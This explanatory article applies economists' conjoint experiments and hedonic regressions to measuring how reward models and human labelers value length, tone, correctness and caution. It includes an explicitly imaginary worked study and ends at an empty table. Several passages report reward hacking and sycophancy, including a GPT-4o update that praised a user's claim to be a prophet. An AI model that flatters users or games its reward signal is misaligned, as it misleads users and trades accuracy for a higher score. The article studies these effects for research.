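# Conjoint and hedonic analysis of reward models: how they and human labelers value length, tone, correctness and safety

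## Reward models, human labels and two ways to measure what is valued

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives any response to a prompt a single numerical score. It learns to do so from the choices that human labelers, often paid contractors, make between responses. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which the score stands in for a person's judgment. A labeler who prefers one answer to another may be reacting to its length, tone, accuracy or caution about a dangerous request. These describable properties of a response are called its attributes. The score combines them all, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much of it comes from correct facts and how much from a friendly opening line.

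Economists and market researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed, because a shopper's choice or the price of a car also reflects many attributes at once. They developed two ways to separate the attributes' effects. In a conjoint experiment, a researcher varies the attributes and records what people choose. In a hedonic regression, a researcher relates existing prices to attributes that nobody randomized. Both methods aim to estimate an attribute's valuation, which is the change in score, or in the log-odds of being chosen, that goes with a given change in that attribute while the others stay fixed.

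### How labelers compare responses

Judging which of two answers is better is usually easier than writing a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as a core reason why developers collect comparisons. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, a labeler held a conversation with a model and chose between two possible answers on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. With an even number of points, the scale has no midpoint for a tie, unlike a five-point scale. Some projects ask for rankings instead. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

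Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the labeler preferred. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2's reward models, training them to score the two responses further apart when labelers had a clearer favorite. It dropped this method for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

The remaining record shows only that the chosen response beat one alternative, and both may have been wrong. Labelers work from long written instructions, but Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow these or their own tastes. Labelers are known to give too much weight to the opening of a response and to favor answers that agree with the user (sycophancy). They also favor long or heavily formatted answers, a bias that developers find easier to detect and correct.

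### From choices to a score

A typical reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. To train it, developers need a formula that links scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and P(A over B) is the probability that a labeler picks A. That probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when A leads by one point, and about 88 percent when it leads by two. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so confident mistakes affect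 training the most.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's 1952 formalization, and note that it has long been used to rank players in sports. They add that the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change its result. For a reward model, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. A poem with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than code with a score of 1.

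An LLM judge does a similar job to a reward model, but it is a general language model prompted to compare two responses. The prompt written for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. The judge writes an explanation, then picks a winner or declares a tie. This verdict is like a labeler's, whereas a reward model returns a number for each response. The judge doesn't have to be trained on new human choices, and a developer can try to change what it rewards by editing the prompt. Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than reward models on benchmarks built for reward models, although many developers use judges as a cheaper source of preference data.

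### Why training amplifies what the score rewards

Developers can use a finished reward model simply to pick the best of several candidate answers. In RLHF they go further and train on its scores. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle then repeats, often thousands of times. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty:

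training reward = r(response) − λ × (KL divergence from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets the penalty per unit of movement. Lambert derives that the ideally trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ).

Because of that exponential, small valuations can have large effects. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer that opens with a compliment. Between two otherwise equal answers, half a point corresponds to labelers choosing the flattering one only 62 percent of the time. But if λ is 0.1, the odds of the flattering version at the end point are higher by a factor of e^5, or about 148. A model that used to open one answer in a hundred with a compliment would do so in about six out of ten. This can happen even if the reward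 model captures the labelers' preference accurately, and any error in the reward model is amplified in the same way.

Researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimization when a language model raises its score through features that do not serve users. Unlike a model that overfits by memorizing its training examples, this model also gets better at earning the score on new prompts, but the score was an imperfect target from the start. Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

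Anthropic's researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. If anything, the test is lenient, because both halves came from the same pool of comparisons. A bias common to the whole pool, such as a preference for long answers, would raise both scores and go unnoticed.

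Some cases are crude, such as a model that repeats rare words because they happen to raise the score. Others resemble ordinary flattery. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it told a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behavior when it gives too much weight to support relative to accuracy. Testing this requires a way to measure the relative value placed on each.

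### A utility function with hidden attributes

Conditional logit, a standard tool economists use to estimate valuations from choices, has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. Daniel McFadden developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the best-known version appeared in his working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, prompted the work when she needed a way to analyze how officials select highway routes. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on psychologists' work on choice and then, in 1971, applied the models to travel in Pittsburgh, including people's choice of transport mode.

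The reasoning starts from utility, the economist's term for how much an option is worth to the person choosing. Each option has a systematic utility u plus a random part that the researcher cannot see, and the person takes whichever total is higher. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is exactly σ(u₁ − u₂). McFadden's model then builds u out of attributes. With two options, the formula in McFadden (1976), *Quantal Choice Analysis*, is

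P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(z₁ − z₂)))

where z₁ and z₂ list the attributes of the two options, such as travel time and fare, and w holds one weight per attribute. Write r for w·z and the Bradley–Terry formula reappears, term for term.

A reward model is thus already a utility function estimated from choices. In McFadden's approach, an economist decides in advance which attributes count and estimates one weight for each, so the results show how much each attribute is valued. A reward model instead learns r directly from text with a neural network, which Fang and colleagues treat as another extension of the Bradley–Terry model. The network may respond to length or politeness, but it has no labeled weight for either.

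Because of this kinship, reward models also inherit the assumptions of choice models. A single score per response implies one consistent ranking. If a labeler prefers A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its warmth, no three scores can reproduce those choices. A standard reward model also combines different people's tastes. If half of the labelers like jokes and half dislike them, the fitted score may show indifference. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert adds that the score also reflects the labeler's culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison. Any valuation recovered from the score will therefore reflect these influences as well as the labelers' tastes.

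### Conjoint experiments

Conjoint analysis began in measurement theory. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey asked when a person's ranking of items with several attributes can be expressed as a sum of values, one for each attribute. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits the economist Gérard Debreu with introducing the same kind of measurement in 1960. Market researchers made the idea a practical tool after a 1971 article by Paul Green and Vithala Rao.

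For example, a researcher might invent pairs of flights that differ at random in fare, number of stops and legroom, and ask travelers which they would book. Because the attributes vary independently, cheap flights are no more likely than expensive ones to have a stop. If travelers choose nonstop flights more often, the stop itself must be the reason. This version, in which people choose instead of giving ratings, is called choice-based conjoint and is now the most common.

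Political scientists took up the method after *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) set out what it can establish about cause and effect. The paper starts from a flaw in ordinary survey experiments. An earlier study had varied an immigrant's ethnicity in a news story by changing the face, name and country of origin together, so its results could not show which of these had influenced readers. The problem is worse with chatbot responses taken from everyday use, because two responses usually differ in length, tone and content at once.

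In one experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues showed each respondent six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who varied at random in eight attributes, including religion, profession, income and military service. They used the choices to estimate the average marginal component effect, which is the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the values of all the others. This estimate is valid however people make their choices, whereas McFadden's weights depend on the logit formula being right. But the logit has an advantage for work on reward models, because its weights are in log-odds, the same unit as a difference between two Bradley–Terry scores.

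Researchers cannot always randomize attributes independently, even in a table of candidate traits. In a second experiment, on immigrants applying for admission to the United States, the researchers excluded combinations that respondents could not take seriously, such as a doctor without any college education. Attributes are even harder to separate in prose, because a researcher can change one cell of a table without changing the others, but making an answer warmer usually makes it longer too.

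### Hedonic regressions

Hedonic methods start from prices as they are. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, date them to work by Andrew Court in 1939 and Zvi Griliches in 1961. Both wanted to measure inflation in goods whose quality keeps changing. If this year's car costs more than last year's but also has a stronger engine, some of the increase pays for the engine. Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, applied the idea to exactly this product. The analyst collects the prices and specifications of many cars and fits an equation of the form

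price = base + w₁ × (engine power) + w₂ × (weight) + … + error

Each coefficient is an implicit price, the amount by which the price rises with one more unit of that attribute. Decades later, Griliches wrote in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity* that there had been "nothing particularly original" about that first paper.

Hedonic analysis was in use before it had a theory. In 1966 Kelvin Lancaster proposed that consumers want goods only for their characteristics. Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, then described how buyers and sellers together determine the price of each bundle of characteristics. According to Palmquist (1989), in *Land as a Differentiated Factor of Production*, the method had no theoretical model until then.

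Recent hedonic work resembles reward modeling. Bajari and colleagues predicted the prices of clothing sold by Amazon without asking anyone to list its attributes. Neural networks converted each product's description and photographs into many numbers, which accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the variation in price among products held back from training. But none of the numbers stands for an attribute such as "silk" or "long sleeves", so the model can predict the price of a dress without showing how much the sleeves add to it. Reward models have the same limitation, so estimating how much they value each attribute requires adding the named attributes back in.

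### Where the price analogy stops

The car regression also works on reward scores, with a response's score in place of a car's price. Its results have to be interpreted differently, because a price reflects more than what buyers want.

In *Single Market Nonparametric Identification of Multi-Attribute Hedonic Equilibrium Models*, Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues (2014) describe a market in which buyers maximize the value of a product to them minus its price, while sellers maximize the price minus the cost of production. The extra that people pay for leather seats therefore depends on the cost of leather as well as on how much drivers enjoy it. Rosen proposed a two-step procedure for separating the two, but critics found serious faults in it, and for years economists generally believed that the task required data from several markets. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Consumer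 Aesthetics in Fast Fashion*, Rawat (2026) fitted both a choice model and a hedonic price model to dresses sold by H&M. In the choice model, two customers ranked a pair of nearly identical dresses in opposite orders, a difference that a single price for each dress cannot reflect.

Reward scores are easier to analyze than prices in one respect, because they have no supply side. Developers fit the scores directly to choices, so the analyst has no production costs to remove. A reward score is closer to an estimated utility than to a price, and a regression of scores on attributes can estimate the reward model's valuations directly. Correlated attributes are still as much of a problem as they are with cars. If longer answers also tend to be more complete, and the analyst has measured only length, the coefficient on length will also reflect the value placed on completeness.

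Reward models also lack a market that would reduce the premium on an overvalued feature. When car buyers overpay for a feature, manufacturers add it to more cars, and competition drives the premium down toward the cost of making it. A fixed reward model gives the same bonus for a flattering opening no matter how many responses already have one. During training, little except the penalty on drift limits the use of such openings.

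Responses also have no price. In the flight experiment, the fare is one of the attributes, so a researcher can divide the weight on an inch of legroom by the weight on a dollar to estimate what travelers would pay for an extra inch. The score cannot replace money as the unit of value, because its zero point is arbitrary and the size of its unit depends on how consistently the labelers chose. Researchers must instead state the value of one attribute in terms of another, for example as the number of extra words that would make up for one factual error.

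## A worked conjoint study of labelers and a reward model

Suppose a chatbot developer wants to know how many extra words make up for one factual error, both for its labelers and for the reward model it trained on their choices. This study and its numbers are imaginary, but the steps are those of a real conjoint experiment.

### Sixteen versions of every answer

The developer selects four attributes and gives each of them two levels. A response is correct or contains one factual error, runs to 100 or 200 words, has a neutral or warm tone, and includes or omits a caution, such as advice to check a dose with a pharmacist. Writers produce all 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each of 50 prompts (a full factorial design). Half of the correct answers are long, half of the long answers are warm, and so on, so the attributes are uncorrelated.

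Sixteen versions form 120 pairs, so the 50 prompts yield 6,000 pairs. Labelers choose the better response in each pair, and the reward model scores all 800 responses. The developer randomizes which response appears on the left, because people may favor one side. Labelers may also judge a pair differently after seeing earlier ones. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) provides a test for this carryover effect. Neither problem arises with the reward model, because it processes each response separately.

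Each two-level attribute doubles the number of combinations, so a study of ten such attributes would need 1,024 versions of every answer. Researchers often avoid this with a fractional factorial design, which uses a balanced subset of the combinations. They can still estimate the effect of each attribute from a well-chosen subset, as long as the attributes do not strongly affect one another's value. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) used this design to study preferences for computer monitors in *Your Reviews Replicate You*.

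### Two regressions

The developer fits a logit to the labelers' choices:

P(A over B) = σ(w₁ΔC + w₂ΔL + w₃ΔW + w₄ΔS)

ΔC is 1 if only response A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. ΔW and ΔS are defined the same way for warmth and caution, and ΔL is the difference in length in hundreds of words.

The reward model returns numbers instead of choices, so an ordinary linear regression is enough:

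r(A) − r(B) = v₁ΔC + v₂ΔL + v₃ΔW + v₄ΔS + error

The labelers' weights are in log-odds. The reward model's are too if the developer trained it with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, but not if the developer rescaled its scores afterward or trained it on ratings instead of choices. Converting the scores into choices by always choosing the higher-scoring response does not solve this, because a logit measures weights relative to the randomness in choices, and without any randomness the estimates can grow without limit.

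Even in the right unit, a linear regression can give larger weights than a logit. Suppose the labelers choose exactly as the reward model predicts, and both also respond to features outside the design, such as a well-chosen example. In the linear regression, these features go into the error term and leave the weights unchanged. In the logit, they act as extra noise, which shrinks every weight. If the leftover differences in score had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, this alone would shrink the labelers' weights by a factor of about 1.5. For a fairer comparison, the developer can simulate choices from the model's probabilities, σ(r(A) − r(B)), and fit the same logit to them.

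### What makes up for an error

The labelers' valuations are 1.2 for correctness, 0.15 for 100 extra words, 0.2 for warmth and 0.1 for a caution. The reward model's are 1.8, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9. Between two otherwise identical responses, labelers therefore choose the correct one 77 percent of the time and the one with a caution only 52 percent of the time. Based on the reward model's scores, the response with a caution would be chosen 71 percent of the time.

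Dividing one valuation by another gives a trade-off rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. For the labelers, 1.2 / 0.15 = 8, so it takes 800 extra words to make up for one error. For the reward model, 1.8 / 0.45 = 4, so 400 words are enough. A caution is worth 67 extra words to the labelers and 200 to the model. A warm tone is worth 133 words to both, so they agree on the trade-off between warmth and length.

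These differences can change which response scores higher. For example, one response might be short, neutral and correct, with no caution, while another is long and warm, with a caution and an error. With the labelers' valuations, the correct answer scores 1.2 and the wrong one scores 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.45, so labelers pick the correct answer about 68 percent of the time. With the reward model's valuations, the correct answer scores 1.8 and the wrong one 1.95, so a developer who used the model to choose between them would give users the wrong answer.

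The figures of 400 and 800 words are extrapolations, because no response in the study was longer than 200 words. They assume that each extra 100 words adds the same value. The data would look the same if each doubling of length added the same value instead. In that case, a response would need eight doublings, to 25,600 words, to make up for an error with the labelers, and four doublings, to 1,600 words, with the reward model. Adding a third length to the design, such as 400 words, would help distinguish these possibilities.

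Dividing by a small number also magnifies sampling error. With 6,000 choices, the labelers' valuation of length has a standard error of about 0.04, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.23. The number of extra words that makes up for an error in a response could therefore be from about 500 to 1,700.

### Separating tastes from noise

All four of the reward model's valuations are larger than the labelers', but this may only be because the labelers chose less consistently. *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, a study of social care in England, uses a version of the choice formula in which a scale parameter multiplies the value of every option. This parameter is smaller when choices are noisier. If tired labelers choose more randomly, all their estimated valuations shrink by the same proportion, even though their tastes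 and trade-off rates stay the same.

If the reward model weighted the attributes in the same proportions as the labelers, but on a scale 1.5 times as large, its valuations would match the third column of numbers below. The last column shows how far its actual valuations differ from these.

| Change in the response | Labelers | Reward model | Labelers × 1.5 | Model's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
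| Correct instead of one error | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 100 extra words | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Warm instead of neutral | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Caution included | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The excess is the difference that scale cannot explain, and it is by far the largest for caution. But the factor of 1.5 is correct only if the labelers and the model value correctness equally. If the developer instead assumes that they value length equally, the factor is 3. Warmth then matches too, the model's weight on correctness is half the labelers', and its weight on caution is still too high. The same estimates can therefore describe a model that overvalues length, warmth and caution, or one that undervalues correctness and overvalues caution. The trade-off rates are the same in both descriptions, so they are the safer result to report.

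Researchers who compare groups of people face the same choice. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* compared Scotland and Sweden, and could estimate the difference in scale only by assuming that one attribute, the purpose of the research, had the same value in both countries. The researchers picked that attribute because an earlier model had shown no significant difference in its value between the two countries. Davis, Burton and Kragt show in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that reported valuations can vary with such arbitrary decisions, and they give examples of papers that misread the results. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) warns of the same confusion in medical research, where a difference in how consistently patients decide can be mistaken for a difference in what they want.

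The Swait–Louviere test checks whether scale alone could explain the differences between two groups. The analyst fits a separate logit to each group, then a joint logit that gives both groups the same valuations but lets their scales differ. The test compares the log-likelihoods (LL), which measure how well each logit fits the choices:

test statistic = 2 × (LL of labelers + LL of reward model − LL of joint logit)

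In the imaginary study, the separate logits have eight free weights, while the joint logit has four valuations and one relative scale. If the two sets of valuations are proportional, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 5 = 3 degrees of freedom and exceeds 7.81 only 5 percent of the time. A higher value is evidence that tastes differ. If it is lower, the analyst tests whether the scales are equal in a second step. The reward model has to supply simulated choices, since a logit cannot use its scores directly. With 6,000 choices from each side, the valuations in the table would fail the first step by a wide margin, mainly because the two sides value caution differently.

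If the first step fails, the second makes no sense, because there is no common set of valuations to scale up or down. The first step failed in *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, where the statistic for South Africa and Zimbabwe was 44.47 and the researchers had to model each location separately. In *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea*, people with a diagnosis and people at high risk of the condition were also too different to combine. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) found no significant differences in valuations among four versions of a travel survey. A failed test does not show which attributes differ or by how much, so the Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 2 Session 1 A Guide to model building* (2025) also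 compares trade-off rates.

### What averages hide

So far, each attribute has had one fixed value, but the value of a caution may depend on the rest of the answer. Suppose labelers value a caution at 0.6 when the answer contains an error, because it prompts users to check, and at −0.4 when the answer is correct, because it only adds clutter. Half the responses in the study contain an error, so the average value of a caution is 0.1.

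To detect such an interaction, the developer adds a term that multiplies correctness by caution. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) does this for every pair of attributes, again using the difference between the left and right options. The prompt can also change the weights. Accuracy far outweighs politeness in questions that test knowledge, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). A study that mixed factual questions with requests for comfort would average over this difference unless it estimated separate valuations for each type of prompt.

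Many conjoint studies avoid the logit and report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is a change in the probability of being chosen. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows that the analyst can estimate it by subtraction in a randomized study. For correctness, the analyst would subtract the win rate of responses with an error from the win rate of correct ones. Without the interaction, correctness would raise a response's chance of winning by about 27 percentage points among the labelers and 33 points in the reward model. A caution would raise it by 2 and 16 points, respectively. The gap between the two for correctness looks smaller than it does in log-odds because a probability cannot rise above 100 percent.

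The AMCE depends on the mix of responses in the study. If a real chatbot made errors in only 10 percent of its answers, the average value of a caution to the labelers would be 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.3. From the study's AMCE, the developer would have concluded that labelers slightly like cautions, but in everyday use they would mostly dislike them. Reinforcement learning can change the mix further by moving the language model toward high-scoring responses.

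De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found the same problem in a study of voters. In the original experiment, 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates, and being a woman had almost no effect on support for a congressional candidate (−0.09 percentage points). But the experiment gave every combination of traits the same probability, which produced many unrealistic politicians. When the researchers weighted the combinations to match the real members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. Of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals from 2014 to 2018, 88 percent had used equal probabilities. They recommend randomizing attributes at realistic rates from the start, or reweighting the results afterward with a model that includes interactions. An AMCE close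 to zero is therefore weak evidence that an attribute doesn't matter. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* makes the same point and proposes a test of whether the attribute affects choices in any combination.

The AMCE averages over people as well as responses. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) starts with the effect on a single person, then averages over the other attributes and finally over everyone in the study. Suppose six in ten labelers mildly dislike warmth, with a valuation of −0.2, while the other four like it a lot, with a valuation of 0.8. Together they choose the warm response about 55 percent of the time, as they would if everyone's valuation were 0.2. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to favor warmth, although most labelers prefer a neutral tone.

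Some choice models allow for such differences by giving people different weights and averaging their individual choice probabilities to get the overall probability. These models are hard to fit with only a few choices per person, and noise complicates them too. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a debate over whether consumers really differ in their tastes or whether some of them just choose more randomly.

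### The same regression on natural responses

Writing 800 responses to order is expensive. The developer could instead run a hedonic regression on the scores of existing chatbot responses. These responses are more realistic, but their attributes tend to vary together. If the developer measures all of these attributes, the main drawback is that the estimates are less precise. When length and warmth have a correlation of 0.9, for example, it takes about five times as many responses to estimate how much either is valued as precisely as in the balanced design.

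Attributes that nobody measures cause a more serious problem, called omitted-variable bias. With one missing attribute, the regression's estimate for length is roughly

estimate = true value of length + (value of missing attribute × its change per 100 extra words)

Suppose the reward model adds one point for a complete answer, and each extra 100 words raises the chance of completeness by 20 percentage points. If the developer did not measure completeness, the estimated effect of 100 extra words would be 0.45 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.65 points. About 280 extra words would then appear to make up for an error, when the true figure is 400. Collecting more responses would not reduce this bias.

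Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, analyze the prices and sales of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon. A simple regression found almost no relationship between the two, or even a slightly positive one, although higher prices should reduce sales. The regression left out whether a car had a well-known brand or a character from a popular television show, either of which can raise both price and sales. Chatbot responses have similar confounders. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that, among the features of natural responses it examined, length correlated most strongly with how factual a response seemed to people.

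### Why text is harder to vary than a product

Randomization removes these correlations only if the writers can change one attribute at a time, which is difficult in prose. A 20-word caution makes an answer 20 words longer, and at the value labelers place on each word, that added length is worth 0.03, almost a third of the value they appear to place on the caution itself. The writers could cut 20 words elsewhere, but that would remove other content. Hainmueller and colleagues call attributes that change together "aliased".

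Adding errors to an answer can also change its tone. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers with specified kinds of mistakes, then checked and edited them by hand because some of the mistakes were missing. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A judge who rejects it may be reacting to its silliness as much as to its inaccuracy. A subtler error, such as a wrong date, would not change the tone, but many labelers would miss it, so a low estimate of how much they value correctness would partly reflect errors they did not notice.

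The developer can reduce these problems by having several writers produce each version and separate raters check that only the intended attribute changed. The regression can also use the actual word counts instead of the planned 100 and 200. A language model could do the rewriting more cheaply, although its edits have side effects too. Some uncertainty will remain because the design assumes that nothing relevant changes except the listed attributes. *MoCa* (2023) made the same assumption about the stories it used to compare people's and language models' judgments about causes and morality with AMCEs. The stories came from earlier experiments, and the paper acknowledges that this selection may have biased its estimates.

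### The closest real experiments

No published study appears to have used a full design of this kind with both labelers and a reward model. The nearest experiment on chatbot answers is Wu and Aji's, which used LLM judges instead of a reward model. They combined six kinds of answers (correct ones, three degrees of factual error and two kinds of language error) with two lengths, about 50 and 100 words, to get 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 questions. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the versions in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 pairs.

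Wu and Aji summarized the results as Elo ratings. The Elo formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so trade-off rates can be calculated from the ratings. The table compares the loss from halving the length of a correct answer with the loss from adding several major errors to a long one. The last column assumes that each word has the same value.

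| Judge | Points lost by halving the length | Points lost through major errors | Extra words that make up for the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 121 | 66 | 27 |
| Experts | 133 | 270 | 102 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 621 | 80 |
| Claude-1 | 268 | 341 | 64 |

GPT-4 took off more than twice as many points for errors as the experts did, and almost three times as many for brevity. The difference in points is therefore mostly one of scale, and GPT-4's trade-off rate is slightly more lenient on errors than the experts'. Wu and Aji attribute the narrow range of the human ratings to indecision, since people declared more ties. The experts' ratings may also be closer together because they judged so few pairs, as Elo ratings start equal and separate gradually. The small sample also makes the experts' trade-off rate uncertain.

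The effect of length on the ratings also depends on correctness. In GPT-4's ratings, halving the length lowered a correct answer's score by 386 points, but that of an answer with major errors by only 151. A single value for length would hide this difference. The crowd workers' figure of 27 words is the most worrying for anyone who trains reward models on such choices, because it implies that a couple of extra sentences could make up for several serious errors.

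The closest precedent for giving people and models identical conjoint tasks comes from political science. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published studies on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. They replaced the respondents with synthetic agents, language models prompted to answer as a particular person would. Each agent received one real respondent's demographic details and the same profiles. The researchers used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing affordable models over the most advanced.

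The agents chose each attribute level about as often as people did, in all 13 experimental setups and with all five models. They usually agreed with people on whether an attribute made a profile more or less attractive, although in some studies the agreement was borderline. Their effect sizes were much less accurate. The typical gap between a human AMCE and a synthetic one often exceeded five percentage points, which is as large as the median effect in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. In the study of climate agreements, the agents' effects correlated strongly with people's and almost always had the right sign, but their sizes were far off. A difference in scale could produce this pattern, but the measures Hung and colleagues used do not separate scale from taste.

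None of the models predicted individual choices accurately enough to pass the researchers' threshold. Results varied between models by more than sampling error would explain, but the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output, made little difference. The successes may overstate the models' ability, because the original findings were probably in their training data. Hung and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how well these models simulate people.

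Xuan and colleagues report better results for individuals. They built agents from Reddit users' posts and comments, and these agents predicted the users' preferences with 87.73 percent accuracy. A person's own writing may reveal more than a demographic profile, and choices between products may be easier to predict than choices between immigrants or candidates.

Data from real choices can also correct a model's choices. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with real customers in a large conjoint study of delivery options. Valuations estimated using the models' raw choices were slightly less accurate than those from a small human sample alone. The researchers then used 10 percent of the human data to learn how people's choices differed from the models' and adjusted the models' choices to match. The resulting estimates were more accurate than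 those from the small sample.

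## Votes in public chatbot arenas

A chatbot arena is a website where people compare anonymous language models. A user types a question, two models answer it side by side, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the best-known site, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), in 2023. It had recorded more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025).

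These votes are hedonic data, with one advantage over car prices. The site usually picks the two models at random and gives both the same question, so neither gets an easier one. But nobody randomizes the length or other attributes of the answers. If a model misreads a question and replies in two lines, the user may vote against it for missing the point, and a regression would count that vote as evidence that users prefer longer answers.

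### How style control works

Arenas rank models with a Bradley–Terry regression that gives each model one strength. A model could climb such a ranking by writing long, heavily formatted answers. To adjust for this, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control, which adds features of the two answers to the same regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

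β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length (in tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and in the number of headers, list items and bold passages. For each battle, the analyst counts each feature in both answers and computes the relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02. The analyst then rescales the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles, and estimates the β and γ values together.

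The model strengths also affect the style coefficients. If better models wrote longer answers, omitting the strengths would make the coefficient on length too high. Including them makes the estimate depend on how a model's answers vary from one battle to the next. Arena operators mostly want the adjusted strengths, but the γ coefficients measure how much people value each style feature, in log-odds per standard deviation.

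LMSYS built on *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which applied a similar regression to the choices of an automatic judge. The regression predicted which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. Using these predictions raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

In LMSYS's 2024 regression of arena votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, in relative terms, had 28 percent higher odds of winning. That would raise an even chance of winning to 56 percent. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were far smaller. They rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, so much of the apparent preference for formatting came from the length of formatted answers. Adjusting for both length and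 formatting, which LMSYS calls style control, moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena made style control the default view of its leaderboard in May 2025.

### Two rounds of votes in RSI Arena

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the same four coefficients for much newer models. Ten AI agents, among them GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people compared the assistants in a blind arena. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it before a second arena opened. The regressions used 795 votes from the first arena and 1,096 from the second. A tie, or a verdict that both answers were bad, counted as half a win for each side. The table gives the coefficients, rounded to two decimals, with 95 percent intervals, next to LMSYS's.

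| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
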